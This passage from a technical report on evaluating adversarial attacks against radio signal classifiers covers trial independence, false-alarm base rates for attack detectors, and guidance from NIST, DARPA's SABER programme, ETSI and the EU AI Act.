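Independent trials are also hard to get with radio. At a million samples a second, 300 consecutive blocks of 128 samples last only 38 milliseconds. They share the same radios and almost the same channel, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. If the tester instead spreads the trials over ten days and the attack never succeeds, the result is strong evidence about those ten days but much weaker evidence about other days. If each day counts as one trial, the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% for the share of days on which the attack would succeed.

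The 1% limit applies only to the attack that the tester ran, under the conditions of the test. For example, PGD would fail in all 300 trials against the receiver that rounds its samples, but BPDA defeats that receiver.

More random trials wouldn't solve this problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker deliberately searches for one.

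### Why most alarms may be false

A detector that performs well in a test can be impractical in use if attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless signals. Suppose also that the receiver handles 1,000 signals a second and that one signal in 10,000 is hostile.

| | Signals per second | Share flagged | Alarms per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 |
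| Harmless | 999.9 | 1% | 10 |

The detector raises about ten false alarms a second, or more than 860,000 a day. It catches a real attack about once every 12 seconds, so only 0.8% of its alarms are real. On a test set in which half the signals are hostile, like the one for AiTViT, almost 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real, and it would look excellent.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because false alarms would still outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 37,000 independent harmless signals with no false alarms. The neural rejection systems and the autoencoder-based detector described earlier used thresholds that rejected about 10% of clean signals, which would produce about 100 false alarms a second at this rate of traffic.

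An operator could wait for several alarms in a row from the same transmitter before acting. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million and still catch 51% of attacks that lasted for three signals. But errors usually aren't independent, because an unusual but harmless transmitter may set off the detector every time. The tester therefore needs long recordings of ordinary traffic to measure how false alarms cluster.

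The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens to a flagged signal. Ten false alarms a second may be acceptable if the receiver passes flagged signals to a slower classifier, but clearly not if a person has to investigate each one.

### What official bodies ask for

Official guidance on attacks against AI is mostly general. None of the four sources below prescribes a radio test for signal classifiers. DARPA's SABER programme comes closest to the field testing these classifiers need.

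*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks and defences. It includes evasion, the kind of attack that uses adversarial perturbations. The classification is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. A radio tester can use it to describe an attacker but will have to find a test procedure elsewhere.

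DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs SABER to find out how well attacks on AI work in realistic military conditions. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), criticises earlier research for often assuming that attackers directly control a model's inputs and have full access to its weights. It treats the results of that research as an upper bound on what attacks can do and calls it an open question whether attacks would reach that bound in practice.

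DARPA plans two exercises for the programme, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each lasts nine months and includes four experiments. In the first experiment, the attacking team uses only existing tools, and in the later ones it can also use tools developed for the programme. The team receives no weights in advance but may try to steal them. DARPA also plans to compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box".

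Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, gives a formula for the team's effectiveness in a presentation with the same title as the call:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a standard scale, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed and has T and C both equal to 0.5 scores 2. An attack that cuts the speed to 30% of normal but has T and C both equal to 1 scores 1.7. Radio testers could use a similar score to compare attacks that need different amounts of knowledge and preparation.

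SABER allows attackers to interfere with sensors by transmitting radio or other signals, and the ground vehicle is likely to carry radar and GPS. But neither exercise centres on a classifier of communication signals. The programme also assesses weaknesses, not defences, and it does not require companies that make radio receivers to do any testing.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025. The document calls for security testing before deployment and recommends independent testers, which fits the stages above. Its requirements apply to AI systems in general, so they don't specify which channels, distances or radios to use in the tests.

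Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also, where appropriate, address attacks such as adversarial examples. The article doesn't prescribe a test method. A modulation classifier isn't automatically high-risk, but it could be if, for example, it were a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

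The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the eavesdropper in the battlefield example. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties for civilian systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
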